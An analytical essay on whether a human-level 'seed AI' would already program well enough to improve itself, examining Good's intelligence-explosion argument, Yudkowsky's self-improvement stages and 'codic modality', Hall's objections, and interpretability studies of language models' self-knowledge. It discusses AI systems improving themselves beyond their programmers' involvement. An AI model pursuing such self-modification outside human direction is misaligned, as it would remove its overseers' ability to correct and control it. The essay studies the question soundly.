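# Would a human-level seed AI already program well enough to improve itself?

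## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence designed to understand and rewrite its own program, and to keep rewriting it as it becomes more capable. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, credits the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who later became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit. The term was in print by September 1998, when *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) listed a chapter called "Seed AIs". In a 1999 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI was meant to redesign itself to be more intelligent, use its new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it ran out of hardware or could build nanotechnology.

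This process is called recursive self-improvement, meaning that each improvement makes the system better at producing further improvements. Human culture grows faster and faster as knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but it isn't recursive in this sense because the brain that does the learning has stayed much the same for tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, called processes like culture weakly self-improving. A strongly self-improving process also improves the system making the improvements, and he knew of no example in nature.

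A human-level AI matches people in general ability, though the term leaves open which people and which abilities. Yudkowsky wrote of an "ability surface" with hills and spikes, so an AI could equal people overall while far exceeding them at one task and failing at another. The claim concerns one spike, programming. It holds that when a seed AI first matches people in general ability, it would already program better than they do, and with more skill than its next improvement requires. If so, it would need no further help from human engineers after reaching human level. Otherwise, it might stop improving until its makers had better ideas or faster hardware became available.

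### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The claim descends from a short passage by the British statistician I. J. Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

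By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than any person, though whether a better designer would set off an explosion is a separate question. The argument therefore doesn't cover a machine that is only as clever as a person. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building such a machine, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good granted that it would be uneconomical, but answered that if anyone could build it, then "at double the cost" it would fairly probably reach ultraintelligence. He gave no derivation for the doubling. This step also depends on people spending more money and adding components, and the machine's own skill plays no part until it is ultraintelligent.

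Later writers lowered the starting point to human-level intelligence. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt" that they can construct more intelligent beings shortly afterwards. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defined the intelligence explosion as a chain of events that begins with human-level AI and leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond humanity. With this lower starting point, the machine's ability to design a better one no longer follows from its definition, as it did for Good. Yudkowsky's seed AI was an attempt to show that a machine only as able as people would be good enough at designing AI to improve on itself.

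### Yudkowsky's stages of self-improvement

The middle part of *Levels of Organization*, a long chapter, describes what a general intelligence would have to contain. Part III assumes that somebody has built one, at least in primitive form, and asks what could happen next. Yudkowsky insisted that self-improvement doesn't avoid the hard problem of creating intelligence, because a system with no intelligence has nothing to improve itself with. He expected the human programmers to do nearly all the work in the early years. He divided the AI's development into stages he called epochs, and gave several lists of them.

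The most important list concerns how well the AI understands its own code. He calls this understanding "holonic", meaning that the AI grasps how each part works and how it serves the larger whole.

At the lowest stage, the AI can transform code without changing the algorithm, the step-by-step method that the code carries out. An optimizing compiler already does this. It translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, choosing ones that run faster without changing what the program does. Yudkowsky declined to call this understanding in any real sense.

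Yudkowsky next considers the transformation of algorithms. His example is a stack, a store from which the last item put in is the first to come out. A programmer can build one as an array, which is a row of adjacent memory cells, or as a linked list, in which each item holds the address of the next. The two pieces of code look very different, and only someone who knows what a stack is for can see that either will work. In 2002, Yudkowsky judged that no existing AI could work this out unaided.

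An AI at the next stage can invent algorithms. It can connect a simple measure of success in its own thinking, such as how fast it recalls a concept and whether the concept was useful, with the algorithm responsible. This lets it invent a replacement and test it.

At the highest stage, the AI has a concept of intelligence as the product of the whole system, and this concept guides its redesign instead of the speed measurements it used before. It can connect the concept to what it observes of its own thinking, and those observations to its source code and stored data. Such an AI could devise a process that contributes to intelligence in a new way and fit it into the rest of the system.

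Yudkowsky warned that an AI at either of the upper stages can invent things, but not necessarily good ones. He wrote that whether the AI's work improves on what the programmers would have done depends on how competent each side is and how much effort each puts in at that point. The list therefore ranks the kinds of change a system can make, and a system at the top stage could still be bad at engineering itself.

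For that reason he needed to list when different systems run out of improvements. A system with fixed routines applies them once and then stops. One that searches for improvements finds a few more, but needs exponentially more computing for a linear gain. An AI that is a more skilled programmer can always find some minor improvement, but only the humans' work opens up new kinds of improvement. The last kind of system sometimes makes itself smart enough to see new possibilities.

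Another list describes how humans and the AI divide the work. At first the AI helps no more than a compiler does. Later it improves a handful of its components, which is a sign of progress but hardly speeds up the project. Then it does a significant share of the work, while the creative advances still come from people. In the last stage on the list, which Yudkowsky called weak domination by the programmers, humans and the AI make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the humans are better at it or have more working time because there are many of them or the AI is slow.

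The list ends there. Yudkowsky himself named the two missing stages, one at which the AI contributes as much as the humans and one at which it contributes more. His other lists have the same gap. The one on self-improvement stops short of open-ended progress without programmers, and one on overall intelligence stops at "infrahuman" AI, which has the basic character of human intelligence but is substantially weaker. He explained that earlier promises of human equivalence had failed and that AI researchers had become strongly reluctant to discuss it, and he called the subject taboo. So the list stops at programmer-led development because of the norms of AI research around 2002, and he gave no technical reason to think that programmers would stay ahead. The omission weakens his case, because the missing stages are the ones where a reader would want to know what skill the AI needs and whether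 it has it.

### The parity argument

Just after the stages comes the argument that carries most of the weight in Part III. Laid out step by step, it runs:

1. People can build an AI and improve it until it has roughly human-equivalent general intelligence.
2. They do so by solving a programming problem, that of making improvements to the AI's source code.
3. An AI with human-equivalent general intelligence can master problems that people have mastered.
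4. Therefore it can master the problem of making improvements to its own source code.

Yudkowsky did not claim to have proved the opening premise. He allowed that some barrier might prevent any amount of human design from specifying a generally intelligent system, even though 750 megabytes of DNA can. If there is no such barrier, he thought it "the height of biological chauvinism" to accept the first three steps and reject the last.

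He was right about that, but he refuted only the claim that a human-equivalent AI can *never* do what its makers did. His argument doesn't show how long the AI would take, how much computing it would use or how many copies of it would have to work together. It also leaves open whom the AI must equal. The people in the opening premise are a team of specialists with years of shared work behind them, while "human-equivalent general intelligence" might describe one capable adult who has never written code. The conclusion follows much more easily if the AI matches its makers as AI designers than if it matches somebody else.

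A second limit matters more for the claim about surplus skill. Yudkowsky described the programming problem as "humanly solved", but when the AI reaches human level, people have solved only the problem of getting it that far, and nobody has yet made the improvement that comes next.

### Parity, programming lead and margin

Some notation helps separate three claims that are easily confused. Let *H* be the programming ability of the AI's makers, *P* the AI's programming ability, and *G* its ability at other tasks, all measured against people. Let *R* be the design ability required to make the next real improvement to the system at its present level. Treating these as single numbers is a simplification, but it doesn't affect the logic.

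| Claim | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | *P* ≥ *H* | The AI can do the programming that its makers did |
| Programming lead | *P* > *G* | The AI programs better than it does other things |
| Margin | *P* > *R* | The AI has more skill than its next improvement requires |

Parity in its plainest form means that the AI is exactly as good at programming as the people who built it, so *P* = *H*. If it is also exactly as good as they are at chemistry, law and conversation, then *G* = *H* and its programming lead is zero. Parity therefore does not imply a programming lead.

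The parity argument does not establish the margin either. The makers' success shows that their skill was enough for the improvement they have just completed, so *R* for the *last* step was no greater than *H*. The margin concerns *R* for the *next* step, which may be greater than *H* if improvements get harder as the system gets better. An AI equal to its makers would then get stuck where they do. If the next step needs exactly their skill, the AI can complete it but has no margin. To establish the margin, the argument would need a premise it does not contain, either that the next step needs less skill than the makers have, or that the AI's skill exceeds theirs by more than the required skill does.

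An AI might make up for a lack of skill by working more. A digital copy of a good engineering team could work through the night and run as a thousand instances, and Yudkowsky himself remarks that results depend on competence *and* effort. This is a serious argument where further progress depends on trying many things, but anyone who makes it concedes that the AI has no surplus of skill and is relying on a surplus of labour instead.

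The programming lead and the margin are also independent of each other. Yudkowsky described a lead with no margin in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which proposed reaching superhuman AI by way of commercial programming tools. One of its later milestones, a system he named Aicore Three, would read documentation of its own code and improve on that code. He expected a superbly optimized design with some new tricks, and thought the system might be capable of all kinds of coding feats but unable to do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation. However, he doubted that it would be creative enough to start improving itself in earnest, so people would have to continue the work. Conversely, an AI with no special gift for code could have a margin if its makers had left some obvious inefficiency for it to remove.

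In his 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky argued for parity and also gave reasons why an AI might have a lead in programming, chiefly a set of machine advantages and what he called a codic modality, a built-in perception of code comparable to human vision. With it, he suggested, an AI might beat people at programming *before* it reached human level in general. He asked how much programming ability a seed AI would show if it had both human-equivalent general intelligence and a codic modality, but he did not answer. He turned instead to the taboo on such talk, and then to reasons for thinking that AI would not stay at human level for long. He later conceded that "we have no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement is located". That means *R* is unknown, so we can't tell whether *P* exceeds it.

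### The outright statement of 1998

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998) records an exchange of views on Vinge's idea that the economist Robin Hanson edited in September 1998. Written comments were followed by two weeks of open argument on the Extropians email list. One commentator, the philosopher Max More, was sure that human-level AI would come, which was what skeptics usually doubted. He doubted the immediate jump from there to "drastically superintelligent thinkers".

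Yudkowsky answered on 7 September with a post, *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), made up of extracts from a longer web page, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998). Both contain the claim that a seed AI which reaches human equivalence has "programming ability considerably beyond what's required to enhance human-level abilities". This compares the AI's ability with what the next improvement requires, so it is a stronger claim than parity or a lead.

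Yudkowsky had two reasons for it. The first concerns *P*. An AI with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and accuracy. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov being able to have a million moves examined in a fraction of a second, and thought an AI programmer would have the same kind of help. The second reason concerns *R*, and is more interesting because the later argument barely addresses it. Yudkowsky held that the hardest part of self-improvement is understanding the architecture of one's own program, meaning how its large parts fit together. An AI without that understanding can only refine what it already has. He cited EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program, which modified its own rules of thumb but could not program new domains for itself. He expected seed AIs to stall at this obstacle while still below human level, so any system that reached human level would already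 have overcome the hardest part. He called the idea that architecture was the last obstacle a guess, and attached "no great force" to it.

The sentence also depends on what "human-equivalent" means, and Yudkowsky used the term in two ways on the same page. In the first sense, it means a full human mind plus the machine advantages. Such a system is better than human from the start, so its advantage over its makers is almost part of the definition. In the second sense, it means a partial human mind whose shortfall the machine advantages make up, bringing its total ability to human level. He wrote that this second system might reach no higher efficiency than its creators had, and might therefore stay at human level for years, through two or three doublings of computing power, with ten years as his upper limit. Until better hardware arrived, it would match its makers but have little or no advantage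 over them, so his confident summary fits only the first sense.

The same uncertainty appears in the small model behind the page. Intelligence (*i*) depends on computing power and on the efficiency of the code (*e*), and greater intelligence lets the AI make its code more efficient. Where the slope *de/di* is close to zero, extra intelligence adds almost no efficiency and the AI has hit a bottleneck. Where the slope is steep enough, each gain leads to another at least as large. Yudkowsky had no measurements of this slope, and he admitted that the bottleneck could quite possibly fall exactly at human level, as More suspected.

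Within three days of the post, Hanson had asked Yudkowsky what he based his conclusions on, if not analogy with other cases of growing intelligence. *Singularity* (Hanson 1998), a message of 10 September, quotes both the question and Yudkowsky's reply: "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". The "thing" was a document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he had begun in response to More's challenge and announced on the evening of 7 September as about half finished. In 2002 he was still waiting for funding to try building a mind. The evidence for the margin in 1998 was Yudkowsky's expectation of how an unbuilt design would behave. That expectation may be correct, but an outsider has little reason to share it.

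*The Plan to Singularity*, written over the following two years, comes close to repeating the claim. Its technical timeline leads from a self-optimizing compiler, through Aicore Three, to a true seed AI called Elisson. At that last step Yudkowsky expected "human-equivalent smartness to produce a sharp jump in programming ability". He supported this with the observation, surely half a joke, that Cro-Magnons are better computer programmers than Neanderthals. Taken seriously, it suggests that programming ability rises steeply somewhere near human intelligence. It doesn't establish how much of that ability the next improvement would require. He added that if he was wrong and a merely human-equivalent AI resulted, his institute would have to announce it publicly and hope for the best, though he thought this unlikely.

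His later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* returned to Good's thesis and made the key issue the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains from the intelligence it uses to improve itself. There he quoted Anders Sandberg's 2010 verdict that the literature had a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Among philosophical critics, Thorstad (2024) likewise argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea of self-improving agents rapidly surpassing humanity rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported.

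## Why might an AI be better at programming than at other things?

A programming lead (*P* > *G*) requires something that helps an AI with programming more than with other work. Thinking faster than people would not give it a lead by itself, because it would also make the AI a faster chemist and lawyer. Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter lists two groups of possible causes. The first consists of things ordinary computer programs already do better than people. They repeat a task without getting bored, avoid the slips people make when attention wanders or short-term memory overflows, and run simple steps much faster. The second consists of advantages that minds in general might have and humans lack, such as new senses, a view of their own inner workings and much closer communication with one another.

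He warned that the advantages of ordinary programs "will not necessarily carry over to real AI", because a real AI is no more a computer program than a human is a cell. People get bored even though single neurons don't, and an AI could likewise make arithmetic mistakes even if the chip it runs on never does.

### The blind painter

Yudkowsky expected an AI to be better at programming than at other things mainly because people are bad at programming. Our ancestors never had to do it, so we evolved no special mental abilities for it. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex, the part of the brain that turns signals from the eyes into edges, shapes and objects. Such a painter could make a picture by reasoning about the colour of each dot in turn, but couldn't look at the result and notice that an arm is too long. Yudkowsky thought programs break so easily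 because people write them this way.

Experience with software gives him some support. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) recalled a project to develop a parallel programming language, which lets several processes run at once. Fifteen researchers and graduate students examined about 30 lines of the project's code over about six months before anyone found a race condition, a fault that appears only when the processes act in an unlucky order. Omohundro also applied Cocomo II, a formula based on records of past software projects, to a million-line program and got an estimate of about 5,600 person-months of work, or some nine working lines per programmer per day.

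These figures show that people find programming hard, but not that they are worse at it than at chemistry or law, since nobody knows how far human chemists fall short of what is possible. Typing nine lines takes a few minutes, so most of a programmer's day must go to other things, such as deciding what the lines should do. A better sense of code would help with only part of that work.

### What a codic modality would do

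Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI the sense that people lack. He gave his fullest account of it in a mailing-list message, *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000), where he said he intended the analogy with the visual cortex to be exact.

A person reading a tic-tac-toe program works out what each line does and builds an argument that the whole program will play the game. If the argument is wrong, the program has a bug. In all but the smallest programs, the reader also loses track of how the lines correspond to the argument, and ends up reasoning about what the code is supposed to do instead of what it does.

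An AI with a codic modality would take in all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory, along with the code's features at every level. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a feature is a missing check for a null pointer. Programs often refer to data by a pointer, the address of a place in memory. A null pointer leads nowhere, and a program that tries to follow one usually crashes. A line that follows a pointer without checking for null would stand out to the AI as the edge of a knife stands out to a person.

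He suggested that the modality might run each line on a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to get a rough picture of what the line does. He wrote that a codic cortex "doesn't write code. It sees code." The rest of the mind would still have to form concepts about the code and use them to design something.

In his 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky drew on research into colour vision to say which features the modality for code should extract. Natural surfaces reflect light in ways that vary along five to seven dimensions, so the eye's three colour channels can't tell all of them apart. Three channels are just enough, however, to correct for changes in natural light, so an object looks the same colour at noon and at sunset. He thought the modality should likewise show when two programs are the same underneath, such as two that compute the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number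 is the sum of the previous two. One program uses recursion, calling itself to get the two previous numbers, while the other uses a loop that remembers the last two numbers and adds them.

The simplest recursive program for the Fibonacci numbers makes over 300 million calls to itself to compute the 40th number, while a loop needs about 40 steps. Comparing the two programs is demanding because an AI would have to recognize, as a programmer must, both that they give the same results and that one is vastly slower.

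### The other machine advantages

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip carries out billions of steps a second. In programming, this speed would help an AI most with tracing a program's execution without running it. A person can trace a few iterations of a loop in their head but has to guess at the rest. However, a human programmer can run the program on the same chip, so the AI gains only in the thinking between runs, and only if it has enough computing power to think quickly.

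In *Self-improving AI* (2007), J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who became one of the main critics of the codic modality, assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at its historical pace. Ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on equally priced hardware would then do human-level tasks 1,000 times as fast as people, and could take a college course in ten minutes. But Hall distinguished a mind's speed from what it is able to learn, and wondered whether a sped-up AI of average intelligence "would simply get a lot of work done" without improving itself.

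An AI that doesn't get bored has an advantage in work that is simple but endless. Yudkowsky's example was the optimizing compiler, which he had placed at the bottom of his scale of understanding. It still does better than people on most code because it can do far more work choosing machine instructions than a person could in the same time. A skilled person may still beat it on a short stretch of code where speed is critical. Hardly anyone does this for a whole program, since the work is dull and a programmer gains more by improving the design.

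Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently advanced AI might work on the higher levels of a program's design as relentlessly as a compiler works on the lower ones. The compiler's success is weak evidence for this, because a compiler works to a fixed standard. The program must behave as before and run faster, so millions of small steps add up. Good design is much harder to measure, and effort won't help an AI that can't tell a better design from a worse one. Yudkowsky expected a young AI to work only on small parts of itself, using simple performance measures that its programmers would supply.

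A programmer who changes one file may forget what another file assumes about it. An AI with a larger short-term memory would avoid this common mistake by keeping both files in view. This advantage may well be greater in programming than in other work, because the text of a program contains everything the computer will do, and a slip in any line can matter. A doctor or a lawyer also depends on many facts that nobody has written down.

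Being able to inspect its internal states would help an AI improve its own code, but not write other software. People can think about their thoughts, but they can't observe their neurons or watch a memory form. An AI that could observe its own workings in this way might notice that it keeps failing to recall a useful idea and trace the failure to the code responsible, which would make its next improvement to itself easier.

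The entries closest to copying in Yudkowsky's lists are the exact storage and retrieval of data and what he called agglomerativity, the ability of AIs to share thoughts, memories and skills directly. Both would make it easier to coordinate large groups of programmers, a difficulty that Omohundro counted among the reasons people are bad at producing software. Adding people to a project often makes it take longer, but copies of one AI could all start with the same understanding of the code, so nobody would have to explain it to them.

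However, copies share their blind spots. Hall observed that an individual scientist can get stuck with the wrong assumptions, while a community whose members assume different things eventually finds the right ones. If fifteen different people could miss a race condition for six months, fifteen copies of one of them would probably miss it too. Yudkowsky had a similar doubt in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he imagined a worldwide pool of AIs that swapped improvements. He expected the pool to use huge computing power to tweak bits of code, "with no greater intelligence than the maximum locally achievable".

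### A fault that spans twenty files

An invented example can show which parts of the work would benefit from these advantages. A clinic uses scheduling software, and one patient has an appointment every Monday at nine. When the clocks go back in autumn, the software moves her appointment to eight.

The software stores each time as the number of seconds since a fixed moment. To find next week's appointment, it adds 604,800, the number of seconds in seven 24-hour days. One file does the addition, another converts the result to clock time, and eighteen more store it, display it or send reminders. Every file does what its author intended, but the result is wrong when the clocks change, because that week doesn't last 604,800 seconds from nine o'clock to nine o'clock.

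The clinic's laboratory uses the same addition to schedule checks that must take place exactly 168 hours apart. If a programmer changes the software to follow local clock time, she fixes the appointments but breaks the laboratory's schedule. She has to notice that the program uses one calculation for two different meanings of "a week", and then separate them.

| Step | What speeds it up | What remains |
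|---|---|---|
| Make the fault happen again | Speed, for trying many dates | Guessing from the complaint that the date matters |
| Follow the time through twenty files | Codic modality, memory, speed | Little |
| Notice that the hour sometimes shifts | Codic modality | Judging whether the shift is a mistake |
| Decide what "next week" should mean | None of them | Knowing what patients and laboratories need |
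| Separate the two ideas of a week | Memory, for finding every use | Inventing the distinction |
| Change all the files that need it | Freedom from boredom, memory, copying | Little |
| Test the repair | Speed, copying | Choosing what counts as a correct result |

Yudkowsky's proposal of running code on sample inputs would work well at the third step. Two weeks in the year contain a clock change, so the hour would shift for about 38 of 1,000 random starting dates, and that pattern would stand out. But the shift is correct for the laboratory and wrong for the patients, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the AI would need to know something about clinics to recognize the error. Inspecting its own internal states wouldn't help at any step, because the faulty program isn't the AI.

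The total gain depends on how much of the work the AI can do faster. Suppose a person spends six hours tracing, editing and testing code, and four hours working out what the software should do. An AI that does the first part a hundred times faster and the second part at human speed takes just over four hours, so it is about two and a half times as fast overall. Even infinite speed on the first part wouldn't bring the total below four hours. If the AI's whole mind runs faster, all the steps speed up, but so does its work in other fields.

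An AI might be better at programming than at other things because of a general advantage such as speed, without having any special sense for code. A programmer can test most ideas by running them, while a chemist has to wait for a reaction and a lawyer for a court. Waiting would therefore reduce a fast AI's advantage less in programming than in chemistry or law. That would make the AI more productive at programming than at other work, though not necessarily more insightful.

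### Can correct code look correct?

The codic modality is the only proposed advantage that is specific to programming in general, so the case that an AI would be better at programming than at other things depends largely on whether anyone could build one. Vision works by discarding information. Someone looking at a wall doesn't need the position of every grain of plaster, because the wall would be much the same with a few grains missing. Code contains far less detail that can be ignored, because good programmers remove repetition and one wrong character can make a program crash or let an intruder in.

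A sense for code could still form summaries. It might group lines that work together, label each group with what it does, then group the groups, until a page of code became "a program that finds prime numbers". Experienced programmers read code in roughly this way. But a program that stops one number too early, or counts 1 as prime, can otherwise have the same structure, and the summary leaves out the detail that makes the program faulty. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest exploit this weakness in human readers by writing code that looks innocent but does something harmful.

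A codic modality would also face a mathematical limit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish. A later result, Rice's theorem, extends this to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. So no procedure can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same results. A codic modality might pass the test with the two Fibonacci programs, but it would have to fail on some other pair.

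Yudkowsky had a good reply to this in his 2002 chapter. Human vision doesn't work on all possible images either. Beyond the first layer of the retina, it relies on regularities in the scenes people actually see. He thought a modality that worked equally well on every possible program would probably extract the wrong information. Most programmers write in familiar styles so that others can follow their code, and an AI could write its own code in whatever style its modality handles best. The modality would make quick guesses and draw attention to anything odd, and the AI would check those guesses with slower reasoning and tests. On this view, the modality speeds up the search for faults but can't guarantee that the AI finds them all.

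The reply doesn't help with faults that depend on the world outside the program. Omohundro began his talk with the Ariane 5 rocket that blew up 40 seconds after takeoff in June 1996 because its software tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space, which can hold numbers only up to 32,767. A codic modality could easily mark the conversion as risky, but the AI would have to know how the rocket flies to tell whether the number would ever exceed that limit.

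### Hall's objection

Hall based his objection to the codic modality on the same point in *Singularity and the codic cortex*, an essay on the website of the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank. He granted that the idea is appealing, and thought this was because much low-level programming is bookkeeping, which computers do faster than people, just as they add columns of numbers faster. But that advantage doesn't necessarily extend to the hard part of programming, which is designing new concepts and new ways to represent things, and above all understanding whatever the program has to simulate, analyse or control.

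Hall called programming "AI-complete", meaning that a machine would need general intelligence to do it. His evidence was the history of automatic programming, which was a strong branch of AI research until the early 1980s but had disappeared by the end of the decade. Researchers in that field wanted a system to write a program from the same specification a human developer would get. One of Hall's mentors, who wrote his doctorate on Psi, the last such project at Stanford, claimed that it failed because nobody could build the part that understood the specification without solving AI in general. Hall reported a similar diagnosis from the computer scientist Lou Steinberg, that understanding a specification much simpler than the program itself requires arbitrary knowledge of the world.

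If programming draws on the whole mind, a special organ can't do it alone. Hall therefore thought it improbable that such an organ would be "significantly more efficient at programming than the whole mind is at everything else". He added that most people can hardly program at all. To improve its own code significantly, he said, an AI would have to outdo a whole sector of very clever specialists, each of whom had spent a career on one of the thousands of techniques involved.

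The best reply is that Yudkowsky meant the codic modality only to perceive code, and left the hard part, the concepts, to the rest of the mind. Painting also draws on the whole mind, yet a sighted painter has an enormous advantage over a blind one. A special organ for perception can improve a whole task when poor perception is holding it back. Hall conceded something close to this in 2007, when he wrote that a properly structured AI would probably program better than a human of otherwise comparable abilities. He still expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but he based that forecast on the poor state of automatic programming at the time, which has since improved greatly.

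The dispute is about how much poor perception holds people back, and some of Yudkowsky's own examples favour Hall. In his 2000 message, Yudkowsky wrote that Kasparov has an ordinary visual cortex, not a chess cortex, and has formed extremely powerful concepts about what he sees. Hall similarly observed that nobody can visualize four-dimensional objects, but people learn to reason about them with practice. If concepts can make up for a missing sense in chess and geometry, they can probably do so in programming too. A codic modality would then give an AI a useful lead, but a much smaller one than the comparison with a blind painter suggests.

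Hall also questioned whether immunity to boredom is an advantage. He joked about a programmer who wrote thousands of lines a day until he learned about DO-loops, which make a computer repeat a step. Boredom drives people to automate repetitive work with machines, software and habits, and Hall expected any intelligent mind to have something like it. This is a fair point about design, but boredom affects people in two ways. It leads them to notice that a task is worth automating, and it also ruins their attention during the part they can't automate. An AI might have the first effect without the second.

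Hall's final argument was that people already improve their own programming. He punched his first 10,000 lines of code into paper cards, and by the time he wrote the essay, he could do with a few lines what had once taken a whole box of cards. Programming languages had become more abstract, and new algorithms had made scientific software substantially faster. People make these improvements by learning new ideas, without rearranging their brains, and Hall had seen no argument that rearranging them would be more effective.

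An AI could use the same languages and ideas and also change its lower levels, so it would have more ways to improve than people have. But Hall's argument matters for the size of the lead, because *P* measures the AI against people, and people's tools get better. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky proposed open-source AI software that would first serve programmers as an intelligent debugger and supply the codic cortex they lack. The AI's makers can also use any part of the modality that works as a separate tool.

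### What language models have and lack

Hall assumed that whoever built a programming AI would first need to understand how programming works, and would then share in the benefit. Developers build a language model differently, by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well, and then training it further on tasks such as writing programs. Nobody designed a codic modality for these models, and nobody can write down the ideas about programming that their weights contain.

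These models have several of these advantages. They read and write code much faster than people, and a developer can load the same weights onto many machines, so every copy starts with the same skill. However, the copies mostly exchange text, as people do. When one copy works something out during a task, the others don't learn it unless that copy writes it down or developers train it into the model. This is far less than the direct sharing of thoughts that Yudkowsky had in mind.

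The models were also trained on more code, manuals and research papers than any person could read in a lifetime, an advantage he didn't list. This partly answers Hall's point about the thousands of specialists, since a single model has been trained on material about nearly all of their techniques. But it lacks their years of practice and may not pick the right technique for a new problem.

In 2026, AI still had trouble with the parts of the work that Hall called hard. Zitong Yang, who had just finished a Stanford doctorate on self-improving AI, told Der Spiegel (2026) in June that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI isn't yet good enough at evaluating its own results. In the clinic example, these would be deciding what the software should do and deciding what counts as a correct repair. Yang was about to join OpenAI, so he had no obvious motive to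 play down what its models can do.

The advantage language models most clearly lack is useful access to their own internals. Yudkowsky expected an AI to read its own program down to the machine code, and in *The Plan to Singularity* he predicted that no part of its source code would be beyond its understanding. Reading the code that runs a language model would explain very little, because that code is short and nearly all of the model's skill is in its weights. A model given access to its weights would see the same billions of unlabeled numbers that its developers see.

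A model also can't reliably report how it works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. It had learned to add and, separately, learned how people explain addition. The study also supports Yudkowsky's warning about machine advantages, because the chip that runs the model adds numbers exactly, but the model can't simply use that ability when it does a sum without a tool.

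Later that year, Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested self-knowledge more directly. Lindsey recorded the activity pattern that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials under the best conditions, and it almost never claimed to notice an injected thought when Lindsey had added nothing. So the model has some, but unreliable, access to its own states. The more capable models in the study tended to do better, so this access may well improve.

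Even perfect success on that test would fall far short of what a seed AI needs. Detecting a thought about capital letters doesn't reveal which weights produced it, or how to change them to improve the model's reasoning. To find out, the model would have to run experiments on itself with the methods that Lindsey and his colleagues use. It might run them faster than the researchers can, but it would still be studying itself from the outside, as they do.

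## Which humans must a human-level AI match?

The comparisons so far have been between the AI and "people", but people differ enormously in what they can do with a computer. Most adults have never written a program. A professional programmer may have twenty years of experience but none in AI, and even the best AI researcher relies on colleagues whose work she couldn't take over. The claim that a seed AI could program well enough to improve itself is much easier to believe if it matches some of these people than if it matches others.

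| If the AI matches | What follows about its programming | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| The average adult | Almost nothing | That it can learn AI design at all |
| A professional programmer | It can write and repair ordinary software | That this skill is enough to improve an AI |
| The best AI researcher | It equals the strongest member of a team | That it can do the rest of the team's work |
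| The community that built it | *P* ≥ *H*, by definition | That the next improvement is no harder than the last |

### The average adult

Hall objected in an essay for the Foresight Institute that a human-level AI would need to know only as much about how an AI works as the average human does, "which is nothing". Such an AI could hold a conversation, plan a holiday and learn a clerical job without knowing how to improve itself.

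This is a fair reading of "human-level", but it concerns what a person knows, while Yudkowsky was writing about what a mind can master. The average adult knows nothing about AI design partly because she has spent her time on other things. Hall estimated that it takes about a decade to become really expert in a field, including AI programming. An AI that started out ignorant but ran at a thousand times human speed could do a decade's learning in less than four days, at least if the learning consists of reading and exercises that a computer can mark.

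However, speed helps only a mind that can learn the subject. Hall observed in 2007 that plenty of people "hit a wall" with mathematics or programming. If the average adult could never become an AI researcher, however long she studied, a faster copy of her mind would reach the same limit sooner.

Thorstad criticized the philosopher David Chalmers, who also defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, for overlooking this difference. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Chalmers conflated intelligence with the ability to design things.

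### Can a human-level mind learn any design skill?

Hall asked in a 2007 paper whether there is a level of ability from which a mind can improve itself without limit. He called this property universality, by analogy with the universal computer, which can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. A mind that can build its equal isn't necessarily universal. People might create an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI might create another, without any of them producing a more intelligent one.

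He gave several reasons to doubt that universal minds are possible. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never create even a chimp-level AI, and people too seem to learn in phases that end. AI programs that were meant to keep learning, such as Lenat's EURISKO, all stopped making progress. A theoretical reason is that every learner needs built-in assumptions about what it is likely to find, called an inductive bias. A learner with strong assumptions learns quickly where they hold but badly where they don't, and one with weak assumptions learns too slowly to be useful.

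On the other side, Hall cited Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method that will find any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations. The scientific community impressed him most. Individual scientists forget things, age and die, but he could see no upper limit to what the community as a whole can learn. He argued that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates a scientific community.

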